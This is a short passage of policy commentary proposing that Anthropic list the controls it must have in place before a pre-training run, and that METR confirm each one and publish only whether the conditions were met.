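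Anthropic could try this with the delay it has already announced. Before January, it could write down which controls must be in place before pre-training starts and ask METR's team to confirm each one. METR would only have to publish whether Anthropic had met its own conditions when the run began, and could leave out any detail that might help a thief.
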